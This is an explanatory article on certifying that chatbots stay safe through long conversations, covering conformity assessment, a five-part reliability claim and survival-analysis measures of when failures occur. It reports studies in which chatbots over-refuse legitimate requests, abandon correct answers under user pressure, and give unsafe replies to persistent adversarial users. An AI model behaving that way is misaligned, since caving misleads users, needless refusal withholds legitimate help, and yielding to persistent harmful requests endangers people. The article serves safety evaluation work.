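# Certifying that AI chatbots stay safe and reliable through long conversations

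## Chatbots, long conversations and certificates

A chatbot is a computer program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models trained on very large collections of text until they can continue almost any text plausibly. People use chatbots for recipes, homework, programming, medical questions and companionship, and some conversations run to hundreds of messages. The companies that put chatbots on the market, called providers, test them before release.

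To certify a product or an organisation, an outside body checks it against written requirements and issues a formal statement that it meets them. Standards bodies and lawmakers are now adapting this long-established practice to AI. Long conversations make certification harder because a chatbot can answer safely and correctly at first and fail fifty messages later. Whether a check before release can detect such failures depends on how the chatbot uses the text of a conversation and on what the certificate covers.

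### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text it receives, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so to continue a conversation, the application must send the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless".

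A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. When the user sends a new message, the model's input contains all the earlier messages and replies in order, followed by the new message. At turn 60, the input therefore includes 59 earlier turns, and a good part of that text is the model's own replies. A mistake at turn 12 is still in the input at turn 13.

This input has a maximum length, the context window. For Anthropic's models it is 200,000 or 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and everything counts toward it, including the reply in progress. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which can happen well before the window is full. Once the window is nearly full, the application has to shorten the input. Some chat applications drop the oldest text first, so a fact from the user's first message is eventually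 lost. Others use the method described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, which replaces the conversation so far with an automatic summary when it approaches a set length, and the fact then remains only if the summary includes it.

The deployed product has several parts besides the model. The company that runs the chatbot normally writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. It might restrict the chatbot to questions about banking or forbid it to recommend medicines. The model processes these instructions as more text in its context window.

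Before release, the provider also trains the model on examples and ratings of good and bad replies, so that it tends to decline dangerous requests and to answer a distressed user with care. This safety training changes the probabilities of replies and doesn't produce a list of rules that an inspector could read. Its effect may be strong in conversations like those in the training material and weaker elsewhere. Many providers also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the user's message or the draft reply and can block it. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch a problem that only shows across twenty messages.

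A new conversation starts with an empty context window, so some chatbots have a memory that carries facts between sessions. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software stores notes on what the user has said, searches them for notes that resemble each new message, and pastes only the closest matches into the model's input.

### Why the same request can draw a different answer later

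A chatbot's input includes the earlier conversation, so the same message may get different replies at turn 1 and turn 60. This is often desirable. For example, a user who asks for a macaron recipe should normally get the standard one, made with almond flour, but should get a warning or a substitute if they mentioned a tree-nut allergy earlier.

Li and colleagues recorded a memory system that failed on exactly this pair. It returned the allergy correctly when the user asked about it, but still gave a recipe with almond flour when the user asked for macarons. They built 125 tasks of the same kind and placed each personal fact in a long history, with 38 more sessions between the fact and the question that depended on it. Six memory systems returned the fact in 76% to 100% of cases when the user asked for it directly, but took it into account in at most 14.4% of replies to indirect requests.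 When the researchers put the fact into the input next to the question, the same model answered 84.0% correctly, so it could usually make the connection. The search step was at fault, because a program that compares texts does not rate "tree nuts" and "macaron" as similar. Even in the best configuration, the right note reached the model for only 12.0% of the indirect requests. The researchers had deliberately excluded tasks in which the fact and the request resembled each other, so the 14.4% applies to hard cases, and ordinary users would probably see much better results.

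Within a single conversation, the fact is usually still in the context window, but replies can ignore it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave each of seven models a standing instruction, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked ordinary follow-up questions without repeating it. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, they checked whether the reply answered the question and followed the instruction. When a reply failed to do either, they asked the model to restate the instruction in a copy of the conversation up to that point. The models could do so in 88.6% of the 79 failures, so a user who checked on a chatbot by asking what it remembered would have missed most of them.

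The same study gives reason not to assume that every chatbot gets steadily worse. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Success rates varied far more between models, from 62.4% to 100%, and one model produced 47 of the 79 failures. In a follow-up with the other six models, the success rate was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 replies at each of these turns, failures rose from four at turn 12 to seven at turn 50, too few to establish a trend.

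Older results were much worse. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) had users state a preference, let unrelated conversation follow, and then asked for a recommendation that a generic answer would get wrong. After only 10 turns, most of the models they tested respected the preference less than 10% of the time. Providers have since replaced those models several times, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The effect of a reminder is still of interest. In restaurant recommendations after 300 turns, adding one sentence that asked the model to consider the user's preferences raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98%, even though the preferences had been in its input throughout. The reminder did not help the two other models in that comparison.

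A chatbot can also do worse because the user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models averaged 90% when they received complete instructions at the start and 65% when the same information arrived over several turns. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The researchers concluded that models that go wrong early tend not to recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants, partly because the simulated users in the earlier test never corrected a wrong assumption. Under either explanation, a buyer can't rely on a chatbot's score with complete instructions to predict how well it will do when users explain a task over several turns.

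### Testing, audit and certification

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards organisations, sets the vocabulary that product certifiers use. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. Because requirements must be stated, an assessor can do flawless work without ever looking at turn 60 of a conversation if no document contains a requirement about it.

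Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might send a chatbot a thousand prepared questions and count the wrong answers. An audit gathers information about the object and judges it against requirements fixed in advance. An auditor might check a provider's records to see whether staff followed up complaints about harmful replies. Both produce evidence. Someone must then review it, decide whether the requirements are met and, if they are, issue a statement saying so.

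ISO/IEC classify these statements by who issues them. A statement from the provider is a declaration, even if the provider hires a consultant who works under its control. "Certification" is reserved for a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A hospital that tries out a chatbot before buying it is a second party, and its verdict has no special name. An accreditation body attests that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial. A chatbot certificate from an accredited certifier may therefore deserve more trust, but the accreditation body has not examined the chatbot.

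A statement of conformity can also lapse. Surveillance means repeating checks to keep the statement valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it if the object no longer meets the requirements. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee.

European product law offers manufacturers several procedures, called modules, that combine these elements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations on how to assess AI systems, lists them. Under module A, the manufacturer ensures that the product conforms, without outside examination of the design. Module B requires an outside organisation, known as a notified body, to examine the technical design or a specimen and issue a certificate. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, determines which procedure applies to which AI system.

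The report also distinguishes two kinds of certificate that buyers easily confuse. ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that certify management systems, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibilities, handles risks and corrects errors. A provider could hold a genuine management-system certificate and still sell a chatbot that fails in most long conversations, because the certificate covers how the company is managed rather than how the chatbot performs.

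Assessors nevertheless have a good reason to look at how a company works. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under Europe's former medical-device directives expected software makers to operate a full quality-assurance system because nobody can test software exhaustively. Conversations are an extreme case. If a user had only ten possible messages at each turn, sixty turns would allow 10<sup>60</sup> sequences, and real users have vastly more than ten. Some reliance on the provider's process therefore seems unavoidable. But a process audit does not measure how often the product fails. To give the buyer that figure, someone has to hold conversations with the product and count the failures.

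### What a bicycle helmet certificate covers

The US rule for bicycle helmets shows how narrow even a sound product test is. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires every model to be capable of passing tests of the rider's field of vision, the helmet's stability on the head, the strength of the strap, and protection against impact. In the impact test, described in *Bicycle Helmets* by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a laboratory drops eight sample helmets on steel anvils. Four take four impacts each, two on a flat anvil and two on a rounded one, and the other four take one impact each on an anvil shaped like a kerb. The drop heights are about 2 metres and 1.2 metres, according to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*. The model fails if the peak acceleration in any impact exceeds 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity.

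The laboratory must also keep the centre of each impact at least 120 millimetres from that of any earlier one, so a pass gives no information about a second blow to the same spot. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for a search for the "worst case", but only among the combinations of impact site, anvil, order and conditioning that the standard permits. These limits are not a defect in the rule, because it had to specify some conditions, and they are published, so anyone can look up what a pass means.

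Under US law, the paper that comes with the helmet is a certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations says the Commission can name the manufacturer or the private labeller to issue it, based on a test of each product or a "reasonable testing program". In ISO/IEC's terms, a certificate issued by the manufacturer is a declaration.

The drop-test result applies to helmets built like the eight samples, so a maker that changes the foam needs new tests. It is harder to say exactly what was tested with a chatbot. Zhu and Yuan logged a dated identifier for every model they tested because a provider's model names may refer to different models after later releases. A company can also change the system prompt, a filter or the way old messages are summarised without changing the model, and any of these changes could affect how the chatbot behaves at turn 60.

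The helmet rule can leave out a second blow to the same spot without much harm, because riders are supposed to replace a helmet after a crash. A chatbot, however, stays in use from one message to the next. If a clinic offers one to its patients, some will write to it every evening for months, and the clinic needs to know how it handles that repeated use, which a test of single questions omits. What would a certificate have to contain for the clinic to rely on the chatbot in a long conversation?

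## What it means to stay robust through a conversation

The clinic needs a claim that a tester could show to be false. "This chatbot is safe in long conversations" is too vague, because it doesn't specify what counts as unsafe or how long a conversation has to be. Engineers already have a definition of reliability that supplies most of what is missing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's AI risk framework (now under revision), takes it from an international standard. A product is reliable if it does what is required of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

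### A claim with five blanks

Adapted to a chatbot, the definition becomes a sentence with five blanks:

- The requirement, such as never advising a patient to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor.
- The system, meaning the exact model version together with its system prompt, filters, memory and way of shortening old messages.
- The conversation profile, which is the mix of users, aims, lengths and pressures from which testers draw their conversations.
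- The horizon, which is the number of turns, or of sessions, over which the claim should hold.
- The tolerated failure rate, which is the largest acceptable share of conversations with at least one failure.

The last blank replaces the words "without failure", which no test could confirm for a chatbot.

The clinic might then claim that, in conversations of up to 60 turns with adult patients asking about their prescriptions, this version of the chatbot advises someone to stop a medicine unsupervised in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 (an illustrative figure). If T is the turn of the first failure, H the horizon and ε the tolerated rate, the claim is P(T ≤ H) ≤ ε for conversations drawn from the stated profile. A chatbot that meets this claim has sustained conversational robustness for that requirement, but may not have it for any other. The hazard, which is the risk of failure at each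 single turn, is a different figure.

A provider could truthfully report very different failure rates for the same model by changing how the simulated user behaves or how long the conversation runs. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 100 questions containing a false assumption, with a language model playing a user who holds the mistaken belief and keeps arguing for it. When the user's messages came from a fixed script, DeepSeek endorsed the false belief within 5 turns in 20% of conversations. When the simulated user adapted its arguments to DeepSeek's replies, the rate was 50% within 5 turns and 92% within 25.

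A robustness claim that leaves out necessary details is just as unhelpful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The announcement doesn't give the rate before or after the update, so a clinic can't tell how many of those conversations still had unsafe responses.

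### Four kinds of failure

A chatbot that rightly declines a request can still give in if the user keeps asking. How often this counts as a failure depends on how the requirement is worded. In a second set of conversations, Tang and colleagues used 100 requests for advice, each based on a stereotype, and counted a failure only when the model stated the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. A reply that told a traveller to act as if everyone in a certain country were out to get them did not count. The researchers recorded discriminatory advice separately and noted that it may do more harm than endorsing the stereotype.

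A chatbot can also abandon a correct answer when the user is wrong but wants nothing forbidden. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) calls this factual sycophancy, a shift from correcting a verifiably false claim to accepting it. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. The model explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this through turn 9, but agreed with the user at turn 12. The researchers also describe a "soft cave", in which the reply never asserts the falsehood but no longer includes the correct fact, so someone who reads only that reply is hardly better off.

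A third possibility is that the chatbot stops following a standing instruction, which may happen even without pressure. Zhu and Yuan count an instruction as standing if it stays in force across turns, is separate from the immediate task, can be satisfied at every turn tested, and binds only until the user changes or withdraws it. For example, "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a single request, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a standing instruction that ends when the user says French is fine too.

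Finally, the chatbot can miss a danger that only earlier messages reveal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, list ten ways in which earlier turns change what is safe. For instance, separate fragments may become harmful once combined, a user may use information obtained for protection to cause harm, or small talk may separate a warning sign from the request that follows from it. This failure differs from giving in to pressure, dropping a fact or neglecting a rule because the chatbot should have changed its behaviour rather than held steady.

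### Accuracy, robustness and resilience

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer at turn 1 is inaccurate, but the conversation did not cause the error. Tang and colleagues found such first-turn errors on 2% to 8% of the factual questions for the four commercial models they tested. They counted these errors in the overall failure rate and also listed them separately. This seems right, because the patient is misinformed whether the error comes at the first turn or later, but the provider has to fix a gap in knowledge differently from a tendency to give in to pressure.

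NIST's framework describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Taken literally, this description would include a chatbot that gives equally bad advice at turn 1 and turn 60. The five-part claim avoids this problem because it compares each reply with a stated requirement rather than with the chatbot's earlier performance.

Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something has gone wrong, and a system can have it without being robust. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers software agents that learn to work together, describes systems that recover well from a disturbed starting state but fail under continuous disturbance, and others that do the reverse. One chatbot might recommend a wrong dose at turn 20 and correct it at turn 22. Another might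 avoid that error for fifty turns, then make it and keep repeating it until the conversation ends.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have ways to measure recovery. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the percentage of multi-step tasks in which a system recovers from its own early errors. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), written for power-grid control, uses the depth and duration of the drop in performance. Either could be adapted to conversations, provided the test continues after the first failure. Tang and colleagues stopped each conversation there, whereas Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, kept going after the first unsafe reply. A certificate could usefully report recovery next to the failure rate, but a recovery shouldn't cancel the failure, because the patient may have taken the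 tablets between turn 20 and turn 22.

### Persistent users and attackers

Salmani and Lewis gave their simulated user a harmful goal and had it pursue that goal for about 50 turns. The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test has no harmful goal but sincerely believes something false. Its instructions forbid it to manipulate the chatbot, feign agreement, or concede, and require a new argument at every turn, chosen from a menu of 23 fallacies plus plain disagreement. Few patients are that persistent, so the resulting rates describe how chatbots respond to an unusually stubborn person. Milder persistence also has an effect. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, and asserting a false alternative made them change 15% to 34%.

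A certificate should keep attackers and ordinary users in separate profiles, because a good result with one group doesn't establish a good result with the other. Testers need to record the aim they gave the simulated user, since they can't always infer it from the messages. In Salmani and Lewis's longer conversations, from roughly turn 20 onwards, an automatic classifier rated around half or more of the attacker's messages as harmless, while the share of safe replies kept falling. The researchers warn against reading too much into these ratings, because a mildly worded follow-up can still serve a harmful goal. They tested only three openly available models on two harmful requests.

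### When a chatbot ought to change its answer

If the clinic's chatbot says that the pharmacy closes at five, and a patient pastes in the pharmacy's current notice, which says six, the chatbot should change its answer. If the patient only writes "No, six" three times, it should repeat the closing time it has and suggest calling the pharmacy. A test that counts every change of answer as a failure would penalise the chatbot for correcting its answer from the notice. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some researchers treat any departure from a model's first answer as sycophancy.

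In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose a better rule, judging a change by the support the chatbot had for it at the time. By this rule, the chatbot was right to follow the notice even if it turns out to be out of date, and wrong to adopt the patient's bare assertion as fact even if it turns out to be true. This may seem odd in a safety test, where people care about outcomes, but it doesn't hold the chatbot responsible for information it could not have had. A separate accuracy requirement can cover outcomes.

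The same researchers show that a low rate of changed answers may come from stubbornness, which a test of consistency alone would reward. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a suggestion that contradicted the model's answer. The suggestion was right half the time. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 was far better at resisting users, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources described as trustworthy. Instructions to resist the user also made models less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources. Across the leading commercial models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in uptake from reliable sources correlated at 0.87. These exchanges were short, so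 they don't show how either model weighs evidence at turn 60.

Where nobody knows the right answer, it is still possible to separate evidence from deference. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, have a model state probabilities and compare them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation ends in a deal at 30%. It then learns of a concession, which it expects in 80% of negotiations that succeed and 20% of those that fail. The rule gives

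0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

If the model's estimated probability of a deal is 63% given only the concession, 66% when an unnamed person also predicts a deal, and 85% when the user predicts one instead, the 19-point difference between the last two estimates comes from who made the prediction. The method compares the model's estimates with each other, so a model with absurd initial estimates could still do well on it.

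Standing instructions raise the same difficulty. Zhu and Yuan tried software that reminds a model of the user's rule before each reply. They ran a small test with seven models and five scenarios in which the user had since changed the rule. An outdated reminder led the models to enforce the old rule in 74.3% of cases, compared with none when the reminder was up to date.

Before the test, someone who knows the subject has to write into the requirement what counts as a good reason. For medicines, a pharmacist would write this list, and might accept a leaflet or a doctor's letter but reject a remark overheard at work. The judge, the person or program that labels replies, then applies the list.

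### Dark stories and needless refusals

A novelist asks a chatbot for help with a chapter in which a nurse poisons a patient. The chatbot declines, and the novelist explains the plot. If the chatbot refuses again, it may be over-refusing, which means declining or weakening help with a legitimate request. But it also fails if it gives instructions for a poisoning that would work in real life, even if they are part of a good chapter.

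*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as asking how to imitate a celebrity's account for a marketing course. In their first replies, 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed, and this rose to between 37.0% and 75.2% after follow-ups that explained the purpose. Users who only complained or rephrased the request got less than those who explained. A test of first replies therefore can't distinguish a chatbot that is sensibly cautious at first from one that would keep refusing after an explanation.

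The explanations also made the worst reply in a conversation more harmful, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the model. The models that were most cautious at first did not end up safer. The researchers knew that the purposes were harmless because they had assigned them, but a chatbot can't check whether a user is a real novelist or a poisoner who claims to be writing a book. It therefore seems wiser to base the requirement on the content of the reply than on the user's honesty. The scene may include the nurse's fear and the doctor's suspicion, but not a dose and a method that would work. The provider has to publish that limit. A toxicologist can say which details exceed it, and an editor is probably a better judge of whether the rest of the reply was useful.

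Over-refusal is also why a certificate can't consist only of a prohibition. A chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never breaks a rule against dangerous advice, however long the conversation runs. Something similar happened in Tang and colleagues' test, where an early-stage model, Olmo-3-7B-Base, had the lowest failure rate of the seven models in the stereotype conversations, 8%, largely because it often settled into repeating one fixed reply. The researchers excluded it from their further analysis.

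Wang and colleagues address this in their scoring, which runs from −2 for a reply that clearly enables harm to +2 for one that is safe and helpful, with 0 for a mechanical refusal. Their test contains only risky situations, though, so it can't show whether a chatbot also refuses harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each in which such refusals became more frequent as the conversation went on, although the models saw only their last four replies, whereas most chat products give the model the whole conversation.

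A sound certificate would therefore pair each prohibition with a requirement to help. That requirement would have its own tolerated failure rate and be tested on conversations that include plenty of ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats being "insufficiently beneficial" as a shortcoming alongside being unsafe. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is best placed to say which requests are legitimate, since a clinic's chatbot needs to explain medicine leaflets and a bank's does not.

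### Earlier messages and earlier sessions

At turn 3, a man writes that his former wife will be sorry she left. He then spends forty turns on job applications, and at turn 43 he asks how to find out where someone has moved. An ordinary answer would be fine in a new conversation, but it is a failure here because of what he wrote at turn 3. The chatbot's help with his CV at turn 20 is not a failure, and Wang and colleagues likewise instruct their judge not to count later information against a reply that was reasonable when the chatbot gave it.

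If the application had already dropped turn 3 to save space, the model's input no longer contained the threat. The failure still counts because the claim covers the whole product, including the software that dropped the message.

A test with only threatening histories would favour a chatbot that is suspicious of every user. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses pairs of dialogues that share their first two user messages and differ in the third, which is harmful in one and harmless in the other. This shows both when a chatbot refuses too early and when it fails to refuse a harmful request. For the man at turn 43, testers could do the reverse, keeping his final question and replacing the threat at turn 3 with a remark about a lost school friend.

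People who assess such risks professionally should decide how much an old remark counts, and for how long. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about this, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention. A certifier would want similar advice from people the provider had not chosen.

The man might also close the conversation and ask his question the next morning, when a chatbot without memory would have no record of the threat. OpenAI addresses this with what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how memory can also make a chatbot less safe, because stored details about a user's life can lead the model to misread a harmful request as legitimate. Testing a chatbot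 without memory therefore provides little evidence of how safe it is with memory switched on.

Whether a relapse in a new session is a failure depends on the requirement. If the chatbot repeats a false statement about a medicine that it corrected the day before, it has failed again, because the duty to be accurate applies in every session. Forgetting that a patient wanted short answers is a failure only if the provider promised that the chatbot would remember. The provider has to state what carries over between sessions. The clinic, which knows that some patients write every evening, has to set the horizon in sessions as well as turns. Patients should have a say in what the software keeps about them.

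## Measuring failure by turn and by conversation

The clinic's claim that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong within 60 turns is about T, the turn of the first failure. To check it, a tester holds many conversations and records T for each. Medical researchers similarly record how long patients live after a treatment, and their methods, called survival analysis, also work for chatbots.

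### Accumulated exposure and worsening behaviour

The hazard at turn t is the probability that the first failure comes at that turn if none has come before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that a conversation gets past turn t without a failure. To do so it must get past every turn up to t, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The conversation failure rate over a horizon of H turns is then 1 − S(H).

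Suppose a chatbot has a hazard of 0.2% at every turn. About 2% of its ten-turn conversations will contain a failure, since 0.998<sup>10</sup> is about 0.98. About 18% of its 100-turn conversations will, since 0.998<sup>100</sup> is about 0.82. The longer conversations fail more often because they give the chatbot more chances to fail, even though its hazard is the same at turn 100 as at turn 1.

Now suppose another chatbot does get worse as the conversation goes on. Its hazard starts at 0.036%, grows by the same amount every turn, and reaches 3.6% at turn 100.

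| Conversation length | Failed conversations, constant hazard | Failed conversations, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 60 turns | 11.3% | 48.5% |
| 100 turns | 18.1% | 84.1% |

A tester who only counted failed ten-turn conversations could not tell these chatbots apart, but the clinic would need to know which one it had because they need different remedies. Making patients start a new conversation after every ten turns would not make the chatbot with the constant hazard any safer, since six ten-turn conversations carry the same total risk as one of 60 turns. It would reduce the other chatbot's failure rate over 60 turns from 48.5% to about 11%, provided that its hazard reset with each new conversation.

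The clinic's target is much stricter than either example. To keep failures below one in 1,000 conversations of 60 turns, a chatbot with a constant hazard could fail on no more than about one turn in 60,000.

### Conversations that end before anything fails

Many test conversations end without a failure. Statisticians call these conversations censored, because the tester knows only that T is larger than the number of turns held. Leaving them out would make the chatbot look far worse than it is, while counting them as safe for the full horizon could make it look better than it is.

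Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot. Four see a failure in the first ten turns, 46 leave after turn 10 without seeing one, and 50 continue to turn 20, of whom five see a failure. Dividing nine failures by 100 people gives 9%, but nearly half of them never tried turns 11 to 20. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates, for each turn, the share of conversations still running without a failure that get through that turn without one, then multiplies these shares together. Here the result is 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864, which means a failure rate of 13.6% over 20 turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for models that handle both images and text, used this estimator on ten-turn dialogues and counted those that stayed safe throughout as censored.

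The calculation assumes that the people who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. Patients may leave because an answer reassured them or stay because they are still worried, so the assumption may well be wrong for records of actual use. A tester can avoid most of this problem by fixing each conversation's length in advance.

Some researchers also report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time to the event, counted only up to the horizon. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it over episodes of up to 20 steps for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. For the two chatbots in the table, the restricted mean over 100 turns would be about 91 turns with the constant hazard and 62 with the rising hazard.

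### Three rates from the same replies

A provider can report failures by turn in more than one way, and the figures may move in opposite directions. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same 500 scripted three-turn medical conversations. In each conversation, the user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves, and asks for help with medication. The user then repeats the request in different words in two follow-up messages. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave the user something to act on, such as a drug, a dose or a way to obtain it.

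The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. The hazard at each turn is the share of still-safe conversations that fail for the first time. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 first failed at turn 2, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the 1,350 still safe after that, 224 first failed at turn 3, a hazard of 16.6%. The share of unsafe replies at turn 3 was much higher than the hazard because nearly nine in ten of those replies came from conversations that had already failed.

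The conversation failure rate, meaning the share of the 4,000 conversations with at least one unsafe reply, was 71.6%, higher than any of these figures. The rate at turn 3 was lower partly because 495 conversations had an unsafe reply at turn 2 but a safe one at turn 3.

A clinic that wants to know how many patients will receive dangerous advice needs the conversation failure rate. To know what a patient who reaches turn 60 is likely to see, it needs the share of unsafe replies at that turn. An engineer who wants to know when safe conversations break down needs the hazard. The average over all replies, 47.5% unsafe in this test, can't replace any of these three measures. With the same average, anywhere from 47.5% to 100% of conversations could have contained a failure, depending on how the unsafe replies were distributed.

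Jamil and Schmitt chose difficult cases, gave the models no system prompt and switched off extended reasoning where they could, so their rates don't describe an ordinary clinic's chatbot. The automatic judge seems reliable enough for the comparison, because it agreed with two physicians' settled labels on 94.3% of the replies they checked.

### Why a falling hazard can mislead

The drop from 53.7% to 16.6% may reflect which conversations remained after turn 2, rather than models becoming more careful. Among conversations that began safely, the share that later failed ranged across the eight models from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many conversations with the weakest models had already failed by turn 3, so the remaining ones probably came mostly from the stronger models. The follow-up messages also differed in kind, which may have contributed to the drop.

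A mixture like this can make the overall hazard fall even if no conversation becomes safer. If 100 conversations have a constant hazard of 20% and 900 have a constant hazard of 0.1%, the overall hazard at turn 1 is 2.1%. By turn 20, only one or two of the risky conversations are left, and the overall hazard has fallen to 0.13%.

The same ambiguity affects the results for the persistent simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test of false beliefs. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 50% of the time within 5 turns and 92% within 25, which corresponds to an average hazard of about 13% per turn over the first 5 turns and 9% over the next 20. DeepSeek may have become firmer as the conversations went on, or the questions it had not failed by turn 5 may have been ones it was firm on from the start.

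Researchers have also debated this problem when measuring AI agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate would then have a fixed half-life, halving each time the task length grew by a set amount. Ord later concluded from newer analyses that the chance of failing per minute declines as a task goes on.

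*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind both conclusions can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Zhao's simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but some tasks were harder than others. A standard fit still produced a shape value of 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and anything lower means a falling one. Zhao also proves that hazards rising within every task could produce the same overall curve.

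Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. Suppose testers run each scenario three times with the same simulated user and aim, twice for 30 turns and once for 60. If each scenario has its own constant per-turn hazard h, the chance that both short runs stay safe is (1 − h)<sup>30</sup> × (1 − h)<sup>30</sup>, which equals the chance that the long run stays safe. This holds however much the scenarios differ from each other. If the hazard rises during a conversation, both short runs will stay safe more often than the long run does, because neither includes the riskier second half. If the hazard falls, the long run will stay safe more often.

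The check works only if the two short runs are independent. A model set to give nearly the same reply every time will tend to pass or fail both, and the tester may mistake that for a rising hazard. Zhao therefore prefers to compare runs launched in separate batches. In one release of agent data from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI can complete, such comparisons pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Because METR tested tasks rather than conversations, the result may not hold for chatbots, even if the method can be applied to them.

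### The time-to-inconsistency study

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis to study when chatbots abandon correct answers. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. After its first answer, the model received up to eight follow-up messages, each pressuring it in a different way. One asked whether it was sure, others insulted it, appealed to expertise or claimed that most people disagreed, and two proposed a specific wrong answer. The researchers kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, which left 36,951 turns. They defined the event as the first answer that departed from the correct one, and treated conversations without such an answer after eight rounds as censored.

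They then tried to predict when each conversation would fail from the model, the subject, the difficulty, the length of the messages and how much the messages changed from one round to the next. For this they fitted several kinds of statistical model:

- A Cox model starts from a baseline hazard for each round and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the conversation's features. In its basic form, the effect of a feature on the hazard is the same at every round.
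- An accelerated-failure-time model stretches or shrinks the time to failure. A feature with a factor of 0.5 halves the typical number of rounds before the model gives in.
- A random survival forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts conversations into groups with different survival curves. It requires no formula for the effect of a feature.

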